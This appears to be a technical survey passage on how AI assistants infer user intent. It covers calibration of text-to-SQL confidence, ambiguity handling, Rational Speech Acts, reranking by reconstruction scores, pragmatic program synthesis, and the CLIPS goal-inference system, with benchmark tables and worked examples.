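Later work suggests that recalibration can correct much of the overconfidence on SQL. Liu, Wang and colleagues took the probability that a model gave its whole query and applied Platt scaling, which uses held-out examples to fit a curve from raw scores to observed accuracy. They then sampled 20 queries per question and added a measure of how often each clause recurred. In one example, a clause that selected a shipment number instead of an invoice number appeared in only 15% of the samples. The table gives ECE on a scale of 0 to 1. BIRD is a benchmark with harder questions and messier databases than Spider.

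| Dataset and model | Raw probability | Platt scaling | With clause frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5 3B | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| Spider, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.416 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.234 | 0.055 | 0.031 |

On BIRD, the two models' raw confidence scores had Brier scores of 0.238 and 0.287, where lower is better. Giving every query the model's average accuracy would have done better, at 0.230 and 0.249. With clause frequencies, the Brier scores improved to 0.195 and 0.214, though this is still far from identifying every bad query.

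Uncertainty measures are also weak in general programming. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 23 of them on four open code models. Given one program that fails its tests and one that passes, a perfect measure would always rate the failing one as less certain, and random guessing would do so half the time. None of the 23 did so more than 70% of the time. Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average, but they were still little more informative than each model's overall success rate, much like those of the parser that gives everything 0.72. These models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading ones.

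A calibrated score also depends on how correctness was judged. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, set a confidence threshold so that wrong answers should make up at most 10% of all questions, with refusals counted as harmless. They judged correctness in the usual way, by comparing each query's results with the reference query's on the benchmark's own database. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two models without seeing the automatic marks, the wrong answers came to 20.0% and 17.2%. Automatic marking can fail because two different queries can return the same table by chance, and because the benchmark's reference query is sometimes wrong.

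Current models still tend to answer flawed questions instead of pointing out the flaw. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 1,800 database questions that had been made ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to answer, along with the sound originals. Without a warning, the models noticed 32% of the flaws on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed 49%. When warned that a question might contain an error, GPT-6.1 Sol noticed 72% of the flaws, up from 42%, and still wrote queries for 96% of the sound questions. When told that there was a flaw, it noticed 93% but wrote queries for only 35% of the sound questions. Some of that drop is reasonable, because the prompt's claim was evidence of a flaw even when it was false.

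Models often don't mention that a request is ambiguous, even when they can handle both readings. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested models on 204 ambiguous requests, asking them to state any assumptions and give queries for other readings. One request was for the "average rental price per day" of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the average of the daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average duration is $1.50. Among the requests where a model could compute both answers when asked for each separately, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%.

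This is a problem for any confidence score that relies on agreement between samples. Xu and colleagues drew five queries from each model for 55 of the requests, without asking for explanations, and no model produced both readings for more than 14 of them. The samples mostly repeated one reading, so an assistant that counted agreement would have been confident about an ambiguous request. Training can help. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) rewarded a small model for covering every valid reading of an ambiguous question and penalised it for inventing extra readings of a clear one. The model covered more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with.

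Once the user has picked a reading, the assistant still has to make the program reflect that choice. Many systems rewrite the request to include it. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting usually preserved the choice but sometimes changed a formula or dropped a column the user had asked for. Keeping the original request word for word and adding the choice as one clause raised the share of readings that got the right query by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points. DidYouMean's best variant instead replaced the user's words with a paraphrase. That probably helped because MISO had trouble with unusual phrasing, which is a much smaller problem for current models.

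## Choosing the program that best explains the instruction

A user whose disk is nearly full types "delete the log files". The instruction fits two programs, one that deletes only the old logs and one that deletes every log. A user who wanted the second could have ruled out the first by adding the word "all", so its absence is some evidence that this user wants to keep the recent logs.

This argument goes from a possible program to the probability that it would produce these words, which is the channel model P(u | z). The calendar and database parsers mostly work in the other direction, from the words to a program. So far, the channel model has mainly described accidents, such as slips and mishearings. But people also choose their words, and a channel model that includes those choices can use the words they left out as evidence.

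### Rational Speech Acts

The standard model of such choices is Rational Speech Acts (RSA), which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, present it as three layers of reasoning. A literal listener, L₀, rules out programs that the words don't fit. A pragmatic speaker, S₁, prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right program and avoids words that take effort. A pragmatic listener, L₁, uses that speaker as the channel model in Bayes' rule:

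L₀(z | u) ∝ P(z) × (1 if u fits z, otherwise 0)

S₁(u | z) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(z | u) − C(u)])

L₁(z | u) ∝ P(z) × S₁(u | z)

C(u) is the penalty for producing the utterance, such as the effort of typing a longer one. The rationality parameter α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best utterance. With α = 1 and no penalties, the speaker uses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would choose the intended program after hearing it. Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's rule is a mathematical version of the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers are truthful, informative and brief.

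With equal priors, the log-files example works out as follows:

| | "Delete the log files" | "Delete all the log files" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener: old logs only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Literal listener: all logs | 0.5 | 1 |
| Speaker who wants old logs only uses these words | 1 | 0 |
| Speaker who wants all logs uses these words | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener: old logs only | 0.75 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener: all logs | 0.25 | 1 |

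For a speaker who wants all the logs deleted, the longer command is twice as useful because it always succeeds, while the shorter one succeeds half the time. This speaker therefore uses the shorter command one time in three. A speaker who wants only the old logs deleted always uses the shorter command, because this small example offers no other command for that purpose. After hearing the shorter command, the pragmatic listener favours "old logs only" by 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

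The prior can still outweigh this. Suppose the nearly full disk makes "all logs" three times as probable as "old logs only" before the user types anything. If the speaker still expects a literal listener to treat the two programs as equally likely, the prior cancels the evidence from the missing word, and the pragmatic listener's probability for "old logs only" returns to 0.5. If the speaker expects the literal listener to know about the disk too, the shorter command becomes a better way to ask for every log, and that probability falls to 0.44. Both readings call for deleting the old logs, so the assistant can delete those and ask about the rest.

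### Leaving a word out by accident

The user might also have meant to type "all" and dropped it. To allow for that, the channel model needs two stages, the words the user chose (w) and the words that arrived (u):

P(u | z) = Σ P(u | w) × S₁(w | z)

Suppose users accidentally drop "all" 10% of the time. Of those who want every log deleted, a third choose the shorter command and a tenth of the other two-thirds send it by mistake, so 40% send it in total. The probability of "old logs only" then falls from 0.75 to 1 / 1.4, or about 0.71.

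Deliberate choice makes the missing word informative, and accidents make it less so. How much the accidents matter depends on how carefully users choose:

| How users choose their words | "Old logs only", no accidents | "Old logs only", 10% drop "all" |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| α = 4 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Always the most informative words | 1 | 0.91 |

In the bottom row, someone who wants every log deleted could have sent the shorter command only by accident. A model that assumes speakers never make such accidents would rule out that intention and be wrong one time in eleven. Listeners who stop reading meaning into an unreliable speaker's adjectives behave as if the accident rate were very high. If the rate were 100%, the missing "all" would carry no information and the probability would return to 0.5.

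The model also has to include accidents for a more basic reason. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which extends RSA to figurative language, proves that the ordinary pragmatic listener gives zero probability to anything the literal words exclude. On hearing "delete backup-2", that listener would rule out backup-3, however strongly the conversation suggested it.

### The words the user could have typed

The figure of 0.75 also depends on which other commands the model assumes the user considered. If these include the obvious alternative "delete the old log files", a user who wants only the old logs deleted has a clearer command available and uses "delete the log files" only a third of the time. The two programs then explain the shorter command equally well, and the probability falls to 0.5, so the original preference for one program came entirely from omitting that alternative.

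Adding a paraphrase distorts the result in the other direction, even though it adds no new meaning. If the list contains both "delete all the log files" and "delete every log file", but not the command about old logs, someone who wants every log deleted has two clear commands to choose from. The model then gives that person only a one-in-five probability of using the vague command, and the probability of "old logs only" rises to 0.83.

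Nobody can list every command a person might have typed, so practical systems avoid the full calculation. Some learn a model of the speaker from examples of what people wrote, and others generate a short list of alternative commands.

### Learning the speaker from people

In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) trained two kinds of neural network on human-written directions. A listener turned directions into actions, and a speaker turned actions into directions. To follow an instruction, the listener proposed 40 action sequences, and the speaker scored how likely the instruction was given each one. The system then picked the sequence with the highest weighted product of the listener's and speaker's scores.

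One instruction read "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". The listener alone walked past two objects and continued to a sofa, which the instruction allows. When the system also used the speaker's scores, it stopped earlier, because people describing a route to the sofa tend to write "go to the sofa".

The researchers tested the system on SAIL, a set of routes through virtual hallways, and on three tasks with five instructions each: mixing coloured liquids, moving figures about and arranging shapes. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in the right state:

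| Task | Listener alone | Listener and speaker |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL, one sentence at a time | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| SAIL, whole routes | 24.8% | 34.1% |
| Liquids | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Figures | 70.9% | 72.7% |
| Shapes | 69.6% | 69.6% |

The gains were largest on whole routes, probably because one misread sentence throws off every step after it. Adding any second model might have helped a little, so Fried and colleagues also compared a group of ten listeners and ten speakers with a group of twenty listeners. The mixed group did better in all four comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points, which suggests that asking the reverse question helped beyond the effect of adding more models.

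The same method helped much more when the system wrote the instructions. The speaker proposed descriptions, and the system favoured those from which the listener would recover the right actions. People who followed the resulting directions for the liquids succeeded 75% of the time, up from 29%. DidYouMean, the calendar assistant that asked users to approve a paraphrase, had trouble because different programs often got nearly identical descriptions. Comparing how a listener would interpret each description is one way to find wording that distinguishes the programs.

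### Scoring a program by the request it would produce

Semantic parsers can score a program by how well the original request can be reconstructed from it, without any theory of conversation. Jianpeng Cheng and Mirella Lapata's *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker* (2018) added a model that computes such a score. Yin and Neubig (2019), in *Reranking for Neural Semantic Parsing*, added one to an existing parser. The parser proposed 5 or 15 programs, and a second stage reordered them by a weighted sum of the parser's own log probability, the log probability of reconstructing the request, a measure of how well words and code matched, and the program's length.

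A reconstruction score is good at catching omissions. When asked to show all nonstop round-trip flights between two cities, the parser ranked a query that left out "round trip" slightly above the complete one, by about 1.3 to 1. The reconstruction model scored the complete query higher by about 1,000 to 1, since nobody who wanted the shorter query would have mentioned round trips. Another instruction was to raise an exception if a version number did not have length 5. The parser ranked the command "raise" first, without the condition, while the reconstruction model scored a program with the condition higher by roughly 10¹⁹ to 1. No programmer is reliable enough to justify such odds, so the score is useful for ranking programs but is a poor estimate of probability. Yin and Neubig fitted the weights on separate examples, which reduces the effect of these extreme odds.

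On Django, a dataset of Python code with descriptions, reranking raised accuracy from 77.3% to 80.2%. Reranking without the reconstruction score reached only 78.1%. The right program was among the parser's 15 proposals for 84.0% of requests, which is the highest accuracy any reranker could have reached, because it can only choose from that list. *From Paraphrasing to Semantic Parsing* (2021) later used a reconstruction score in a reranker that needed no labelled examples.

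### Coder and Reviewer

Large language models made the method easier still, because one model can do both jobs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, had a model write many programs for an instruction. They then put each program before the instruction in the prompt and measured how probable the model found the instruction. They called the forward score the Coder, the reverse score the Reviewer, and ranked programs by the product:

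score(z) = P(z | u) × P(u | z)

The forward score alone favours short programs, and averaging over tokens overcorrects and favours long, repetitive ones. The researchers planted three kinds of useless program among the candidates to test which rules would rank them too highly. The Coder overrated a program containing only a return statement, and the averaged Coder overrated one that printed the numbers from 1 to 50. The Reviewer overrated a program consisting of a comment that repeated the instruction, because nothing predicts an instruction better than a copy of it.

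Zhang and colleagues removed comments and obviously empty or repetitive programs before their main tests, along with programs that crashed. These are the results for Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, choosing from 25 programs:

| Rule for choosing | HumanEval (Python functions) | Charts | Spider (database queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.2% | 57.6% | 65.2% |
| Coder | 45.1% | 57.7% | 74.1% |
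| Coder, averaged over tokens | 60.2% | 59.4% | 69.9% |
| Reviewer | 61.2% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Product | 56.7% | 58.3% | 74.5% |
| Product of averaged scores | 62.5% | 68.0% | 71.0% |

On HumanEval, the Coder did worse than a random pick. Across eight models and six datasets, the better version of the product beat the better version of the Coder in 43 of 48 combinations, by up to 17 percentage points. But which version is better depends on the dataset, and a developer has to pick one beforehand. On HumanEval, for example, the plain product did worse than the averaged Coder.

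The product also counts the instruction twice. By Bayes' rule, P(z | u) already contains P(u | z), so the score is proportional to P(u | z)² × P(z). If the forward model were perfect, no reranking could be right more often than its top-ranked program. The gains from reranking are therefore evidence that the forward scores were flawed and that the reverse scores had different flaws. Zhang and colleagues justify the product as a way to lower the scores of generic programs, which are probable whatever the instruction is.

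Anyone who read the product as a probability would be badly overconfident. In the backup example, a typed "delete backup-2" leaves odds of about 20 to 1 that the user meant it, even though the conversation pointed to backup-3. Counting the keystroke a second time multiplies those odds by 999, to about 20,000 to 1, or 99.995%. That exceeds the 99.99% needed to delete a file permanently without asking when a wrong deletion has a loss of 999. The assistant would therefore delete backup-2 without asking and be wrong about one time in 21.

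### Pairwise contests in CodeRSA

Coder-Reviewer scores each program separately, without asking what else the user might have said. Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, brought the alternatives back with a method called CodeRSA. It samples ten programs and has the same model describe what each one does. Each description stands in for what a user would have typed to get that program. CodeRSA then compares the programs two at a time. For programs z₁ and z₂ with descriptions u₁ and u₂, and the user's real instruction u, the margin is:

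[log P(z₁ | u) − log P(z₁ | u₂)] − [log P(z₂ | u) − log P(z₂ | u₁)]

The first bracket measures how much better the user's words predict the first program than its rival's description does. The second measures how much better the user's words predict the rival than the first program's description does. If the margin is positive, z₁ wins. CodeRSA puts each program's share of wins and its average log probability under all eleven instructions on the same scale, then adds them.

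One task was to multiply the first even number in a list by the first odd number. Coder and Coder-Reviewer both selected a short program that multiplies any two numbers it receives. The Reviewer scored a correct program higher, but not by enough to offset the Coder's higher score for the short one. In the contests, the correct program won all 9, while the short program won only 4 because other programs' descriptions predicted the short program nearly as well as the user's words did.

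Cao and colleagues tested four open models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on three programming benchmarks. The table shows results averaged over the four models. "Consensus" picks a program that shares much of its wording with the other candidates and to which the model assigns high probability.

| Rule for choosing | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
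| At random | 51% | 59% | 31% |
| Coder | 54% | 64% | 31% |
| Coder-Reviewer | 57% | 62% | 32% |
| Consensus | 56% | 67% | 32% |
| CodeRSA | 61% | 69% | 35% |
| Any of the ten programs is right | 80% | 88% | 50% |

CodeRSA came first in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and beat Coder-Reviewer in all 12. The researchers repeated each comparison with five sets of sampled programs, and the lead over Coder-Reviewer was statistically significant in 27 of the 60 runs. On BigCodeBench, which has the hardest tasks, half the problems had no correct program among the ten sampled, and CodeRSA achieved only about a fifth of the improvement over random choice that a perfect chooser would have.

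The researchers also ran textbook RSA on the same programs and descriptions in four of the combinations. It did about as well as Coder-Reviewer and worse than CodeRSA every time. They attribute this result to paraphrases. Ten programs for one task produce many descriptions that mean the same thing, and textbook RSA treats each as a separate thing the user could have said, as in the "delete every log file" example. A pairwise comparison includes only one rival description at a time.

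Rewording the prompt for the reverse step, which asks for descriptions, changed accuracy by up to 2.6 points, but CodeRSA stayed ahead of Coder-Reviewer and Consensus with every version tested. The researchers checked a sample of 400 descriptions by hand and found that 70% were accurate, 24% were partly accurate and 6% were wrong. CodeRSA is also slow, taking 3.2 seconds per problem in one test, compared with 0.4 for Coder-Reviewer.

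Developers have other ways to choose a program. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) lists four in current use: the program's probability, its similarity to the request, its test results, and a language model's judgment. Tests are not biased towards short programs. But an assistant can't run both versions of a deletion to see which the user prefers unless it has a copy of the files.

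### Do users choose as carefully as the model supposes?

This approach works only if the words or other input people give the system favour the program they want over its rivals. The best evidence comes from program synthesis, in which a user gives examples of what a program should do and the system works out the program. Examples are often as ambiguous as commands. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier system that learned from one example to turn "Richard Feynman" into "Mr Feynman". It took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", and so turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

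Pu and colleagues applied RSA to the choice of examples. In their simplest illustration, the hidden program is an unbroken line on a row of four cells, and the user marks the two middle cells as filled. Four lines fit these marks, and a literal listener gives each a probability of 25%. A pragmatic listener gives 31% to the line that covers only those two cells, because someone with a longer line in mind would more likely have marked its ends. The researchers also had 48 people describe coloured grid patterns, from 17,976 possibilities, to two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic. People placed a few symbols and saw the robot's guess after each. They communicated their patterns more efficiently with the pragmatic robot.

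The full calculation is too slow for larger sets of programs because it repeatedly goes through every program and every example. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) speed this up by running RSA in advance on simulated conversations and using the results to build one fixed ranking of all programs. When a user gives examples, the system discards the programs that don't fit and returns the highest-ranked one left.

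For a single example, they proved that some fixed ranking always reproduces RSA's order. RSA starts from a table of ones and zeros showing which examples fit which programs, then alternately rescales its rows and columns. Rescaling a row multiplies the scores of all programs that fit the example by the same number, so only the column factors, one per program, affect the order. In the log-files case, the pragmatic listener gives the same answers as a literal listener whose prior favours "old logs only" by 3 to 1. The proof assumes that each example either fits a program or doesn't. Once slips are possible, any program might have produced any words, and a fixed ranking would return its top program whatever the user typed.

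With several examples, the ranking approximates full RSA, but it ran over 100 times faster. In a trial with eight people and 3,500 possible text patterns, the ranking system found the intended pattern 94% of the time, compared with 66% for a literal system. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) uses a different method to gain speed, in which a speaker model and a listener model generate informative examples and both train on them.

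The 2024 paper also replays recorded sessions from two earlier studies to see how each system would have responded to the same examples. The last column uses whichever of two ways of building the ranking did better:

| Study, and the robot people were talking to | Literal | Full RSA | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, literal robot | 64% | 75% | 78% |
| Grid patterns, pragmatic robot | 15% | 92% | 87% |
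| Text patterns, literal robot | 28% | 88% | 82% |
| Text patterns, pragmatic robot | 13% | 82% | 68% |

The second and fourth rows exaggerate the advantage of RSA. A session ended as soon as the robot being taught guessed right, so the literal system never received the further examples it would have needed. The rows with a literal robot have the opposite bias, and RSA still did better, by 11 points on grids and 60 on text patterns. People evidently pick informative examples even for a listener that does not reason about why they were chosen, though how informative the examples are varies greatly with the task. Some people in the grid study had also met the pragmatic robot first and may have carried over habits from it.

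These people were solving a puzzle, knew that the robot was guessing, and could see each guess. Someone typing a command in a hurry has less reason to weigh the alternatives, and may leave out "all" because the meaning seems obvious. Cao and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to apply RSA to spreadsheet formulas gave negative results. For the log files, a designer can at least check the model's assumption easily by looking at past commands. The figure of 0.75 is right only if two-thirds of the people who want every log deleted say "all". If only a third do, the right figure is 0.6.

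## Inferring a partner's goal from words and actions together

A person trying to reach a gem in a maze asks a robot, "Can you pass me the red key?" There are three red keys, and the request fits all of them equally well. But the robot can also see which way the person has been walking, and most people walk fairly directly towards what they want. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe a system called CLIPS that uses both the request and the person's movements as evidence of their goal.

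In the backup example, the 98% prior came from somebody's impression of a conversation. CLIPS replaces that impression with a calculation. For each possible goal, it works out how a sensible person would pursue it and compares that with what the partner did.

### From a goal to a request

CLIPS models the person as a program with random steps:

1. Choose a goal, such as one of four gems. All are equally likely.
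2. Work out a joint plan, covering both the person's actions and the assistant's.
3. Act on the plan, with occasional inefficient moves.
4. Sometimes, make a request. To do so, look ahead along the plan, keep only the salient actions (such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, but not taking a step), and put a few of them into a short command.
5. Turn the command into English.

The command in step 4 might be "hand me a key, where the key is red". In the maze, a command contains at most three actions, because long requests take effort. This roughly imitates the informative but brief speaker of Rational Speech Acts, without comparing the command with everything else the person could have said.

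In step 5, CLIPS gives a language model a command, along with examples of commands paired with matching requests, and reads off the probability the model assigns to the person's actual request. The model doesn't write any text itself. CLIPS uses older models that weren't trained to follow instructions, because that training can make a model's probabilities too extreme.

For step 3, CLIPS assumes that cheaper actions are more likely:

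P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(−β × Q)

Q is the expected total cost of reaching the goal if the pair start with that action. The number β sets how reliably people choose the action with the lowest Q. β isn't known in advance, so CLIPS averages over 33 possible values.

### Combining two steps and a sentence

Running the program backwards gives the probability of each goal g:

P(g | words, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(u | plan for g) × Π P(person's action | plan for g)

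The symbol Π means that the probabilities of all the person's actions so far are multiplied together. Several commands could lie behind the same request, so the middle factor is itself a sum over commands c:

P(u | plan) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | plan)

Suppose the goal is either the yellow gem or the red one, and the person takes two steps left, towards the yellow gem and away from the red. Each step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the route, because the person has to undo it. With β at 0.5 and only two possible directions, a person who wants the yellow gem steps left 73% of the time, and one who wants the red gem steps left 27% of the time. Two steps left therefore favour yellow by about 7.4 to 1.

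The person then asks for a red key. Suppose the plan for the yellow gem needs only a red key from the assistant, while the plan for the red gem needs a red key and a blue one. Someone who wants the yellow gem would ask only for the red key. Someone who wants the red gem could ask for the red key, the blue key or both. If these three requests are equally likely, they would ask for the red key alone a third of the time. The request therefore favours the yellow gem by 3 to 1, partly because the person didn't mention a blue key.

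Together the odds are about 22 to 1, or 96%. The steps alone would have given 88% and the words alone 75%.

### Why the assistant's own actions don't count

The joint plan also gives a probability to each of the assistant's actions, and an outside observer should multiply those probabilities in as well. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version of the model for such an observer, who watches a person and a robot work together and infers the team's goal. If the robot heads for the blue key, the observer can treat that as evidence about the goal.

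The assistant can't use this clue, because its own actions come from its own guesses. Suppose it stands still for five turns while it waits for information. If the plan for a goal that needs no help has it waiting half the time, and the plan for a goal that needs help has it waiting a quarter of the time, five idle turns favour the first goal by 32 to 1. The assistant then concludes that the person doesn't need help and keeps standing still, though its only evidence is its own inactivity.

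CLIPS therefore leaves the assistant's actions out of the product. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, it conditions on do(action), which treats the action as set from outside the model rather than predicted by it. The effects of those actions still matter. If the assistant fetches a key and the person walks away from it, that response is evidence about the person's goal.

An assistant working on a computer can easily make the same mistake. If it guesses which folder a user wants tidied and moves some files there, it shouldn't later treat the half-tidied folder as evidence that it guessed right.

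### Which red key, and which red door

Once it has probabilities for the goals, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

best action = the action that minimises Σ P(g) × Q(action, g)

In the puzzle with three red keys, CLIPS infers that the person wants the yellow gem and picks up the key that helps them reach it, without first deciding which key "the red key" refers to. A literal assistant doesn't infer the goal, so it may bring either of the other two.

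CLIPS can use the same reasoning to infer what an instruction leaves out. In another puzzle, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both. In a household test, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out that this means three of each.

A different puzzle shows how the robot can help without knowing the person's goal. The person asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two, doors 2 and 3. CLIPS infers that the blue gem is the most likely goal, but the green gem is still possible. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem. However, each key works only once, so opening door 2 would put the green gem out of reach, while opening door 3 would give access to both gems.

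Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't give the costs for this puzzle, but invented ones show how the rule works. Suppose the blue gem has a two-thirds probability of being the goal. Reaching it through Door 2 costs 10, and losing the green gem counts as 100. Reaching either gem through Door 3 costs 12.

| Door | If the goal is blue (2/3) | If the goal is green (1/3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 2 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
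| Door 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

CLIPS opens Door 3. Wrongly choosing Door 2 would lose 88 (h), while rightly choosing it would gain only 2 (b). By the threshold from the LookOut example, h / (h + b), CLIPS should open Door 2 only if it is at least 98% sure of the blue gem.

The researchers compared this rule with one that picks a single goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and then acts as if that goal were certain. In this puzzle, the random rule opened Door 2 in 66% of cases. Across the household problems, it lengthened the average plan by 22%. Both rules used the same probabilities, so the extra length came from ignoring all but one goal when acting.

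The expected-cost rule has its own weakness, which is that it assumes all doubt about the goal will vanish after the next action. The simplest planner for the Forbidden City guide made the same assumption, so it never asked visitors to repeat themselves. The assumption does no harm when there is a Door 3. But if each door led to only one gem, the rule would just pick the door to the likelier gem.

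### How well CLIPS did

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the maze game, Doors, Keys & Gems, and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulated household where the goals include setting a table and preparing ingredients. They showed the maze problems to 100 people, each of whom did 15. For each problem, participants ticked every gem they thought likely to be the goal and chose which keys or doors the robot should deal with.

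The table gives the average probability each method assigned to the true goal, the share of the right keys or doors it chose, and the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS's plan. The literal assistant follows the reading of the words that is most efficient in the maze.

| Method | Maze: true goal | Maze: right help chosen | Maze: plan length | Household: true goal | Household: plan length |
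|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal assistant | – | 54% | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| People | 0.67 | 85% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | – | – | – |

With four gems, a blind guess assigns the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the system had learned very little from actions alone by the time of the request. Even a perfect method couldn't reach 1, because some problems fit several goals.

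The table is a little unfair to the actions-only version, because in these tests each system stopped updating its beliefs once the person had spoken. When allowed to keep watching, the actions-only version chose 90% of the right help in the maze, up from 40%, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of the original CLIPS. Much of the benefit of words, then, is that the assistant learns early, when help is most useful, what it would otherwise learn by watching.

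The plan lengths also come from a simulated person, who follows a nearly optimal joint plan and works alone if the assistant seems to be acting at random. Real people don't always act so efficiently. CLIPS made one badly wrong inference in the maze because a person's moves were inefficient for their true goal. In that case, the expected-cost rule led the assistant to act confidently but wrongly, while the random rule sometimes produced the right action by chance. Ying and colleagues found a related problem in the 2023 model: standing idle for a few extra turns could distort its inferences.

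### From GPT-4V to newer models

GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of late 2023, did about as well as guessing. It received only the last frame of each animation and no worked examples. When the person requested "the red key", it answered that they wanted the red gem. It also made up labels and misidentified which gems were behind which doors. These errors are better evidence of how that model read pictures than of whether language models can infer goals.

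*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) adapted 16 of the CLIPS mazes, replacing the pictures with text descriptions, and used 20 problems, eight with clear requests and twelve with incomplete or ambiguous ones. The table shows how often each model and a group of 52 people identified the right goal.

| | Two worked problems | Seven worked examples of reasoning, plus extra rules |
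|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | – |

The first column is the fairer comparison because the models there had nearly the same information as people, and they did worse than people. GPT-4o's 85% is 17 right answers out of 20, and 20 problems are too few to distinguish its performance from people's. The result does show that a model that could read the maze could often find the goal after being shown how to reason about one.

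Reasoning models closed more of the gap in a test that used images. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIRAS, a system in which a language model writes a description of the maze and its rules for a Bayesian planner. On 30 two-player mazes, the correlation with human judgments was 0.78 for LIRAS, 0.81 for OpenAI's o3 without a planner, and 0.36 for GPT-4o. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.73, so neither LIRAS nor o3 had much room to improve on that measure. In one-player mazes with an unusual rule, that a key could open several doors, o3 fell to 0.52 while LIRAS stayed at 0.75.

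Helping in real time is harder than judging a finished scene. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested helpers that see only a person's actions, receive no requests, and must update their guess about the person's goal at every step. In a simple grid where the task was to bring two blocks together, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash saved no time. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. Both models ran without extended reasoning because it would have been too slow.

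The researchers then trained small models by rewarding them for proposing goals that made the person's observed actions probable according to a planner, so nobody had to label the true goals. The trained models shortened completion times, with speedups of 23% and 24.5% in the grid. In a simulated household, the best small model reached a 19.1% speedup, against 17.7% for Gemini-3-Flash and 9.4% for GPT-5.2. A trial with 12 real people found no significant difference between the small model and Gemini.

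Like the red-door example, the household results suggest that it helps to consider several possible goals. When the household model had to name a single goal instead of several with probabilities, its speedup dropped from 19.1% to 10.3%. When the researchers removed the part of the reward that discouraged premature certainty, it dropped to 5.2%.

### When the words are garbled too

CLIPS allows for vague and incomplete requests, but it has no explicit model of accidental errors, such as saying "red" for "blue". *Generative Semantic Transformation Process* (Martinsons, Muchovej and Yildirim, 2024) does model them. Its observer reads, one phrase at a time, a description of someone crossing a ten-by-ten grid, and guesses which of four places the person is heading for. The observer doesn't see the movement itself.

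Each phrase has a verb, a number and a direction, as in "went 2 west". With probability 0.2, each of these words gives way to whatever GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, might write next. The result can be "The agent went opened down, walked immediately follows, jumped two went, went 2 west." The channel model for each word is:

P(word | plan) = 0.8 × P(word as a name for the planned move) + 0.2 × P(word | sentence so far, under GPT-2)

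This resembles Wu and Cai's equation for an unreliable speaker, except that some wrong words are more likely than others. Suppose people say "west" and "left" equally often, and GPT-2 would continue the sentence with "west" 10% of the time. Then "west" has a probability of 0.42 if the move was west and 0.02 if it was east, so it favours west by 21 to 1. A word like "immediately" is equally unlikely for every direction, so it doesn't change the odds. The model can therefore ignore nonsense without rejecting the whole sentence, but unlike a spelling corrector, it doesn't take into account that some wrong words resemble the right one.

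The program uses sequential Monte Carlo to track the goals. It keeps 200 guesses, weights each by how well it explains the latest phrase, and occasionally drops poor guesses and copies good ones. This can be practical when there are too many possibilities to list.

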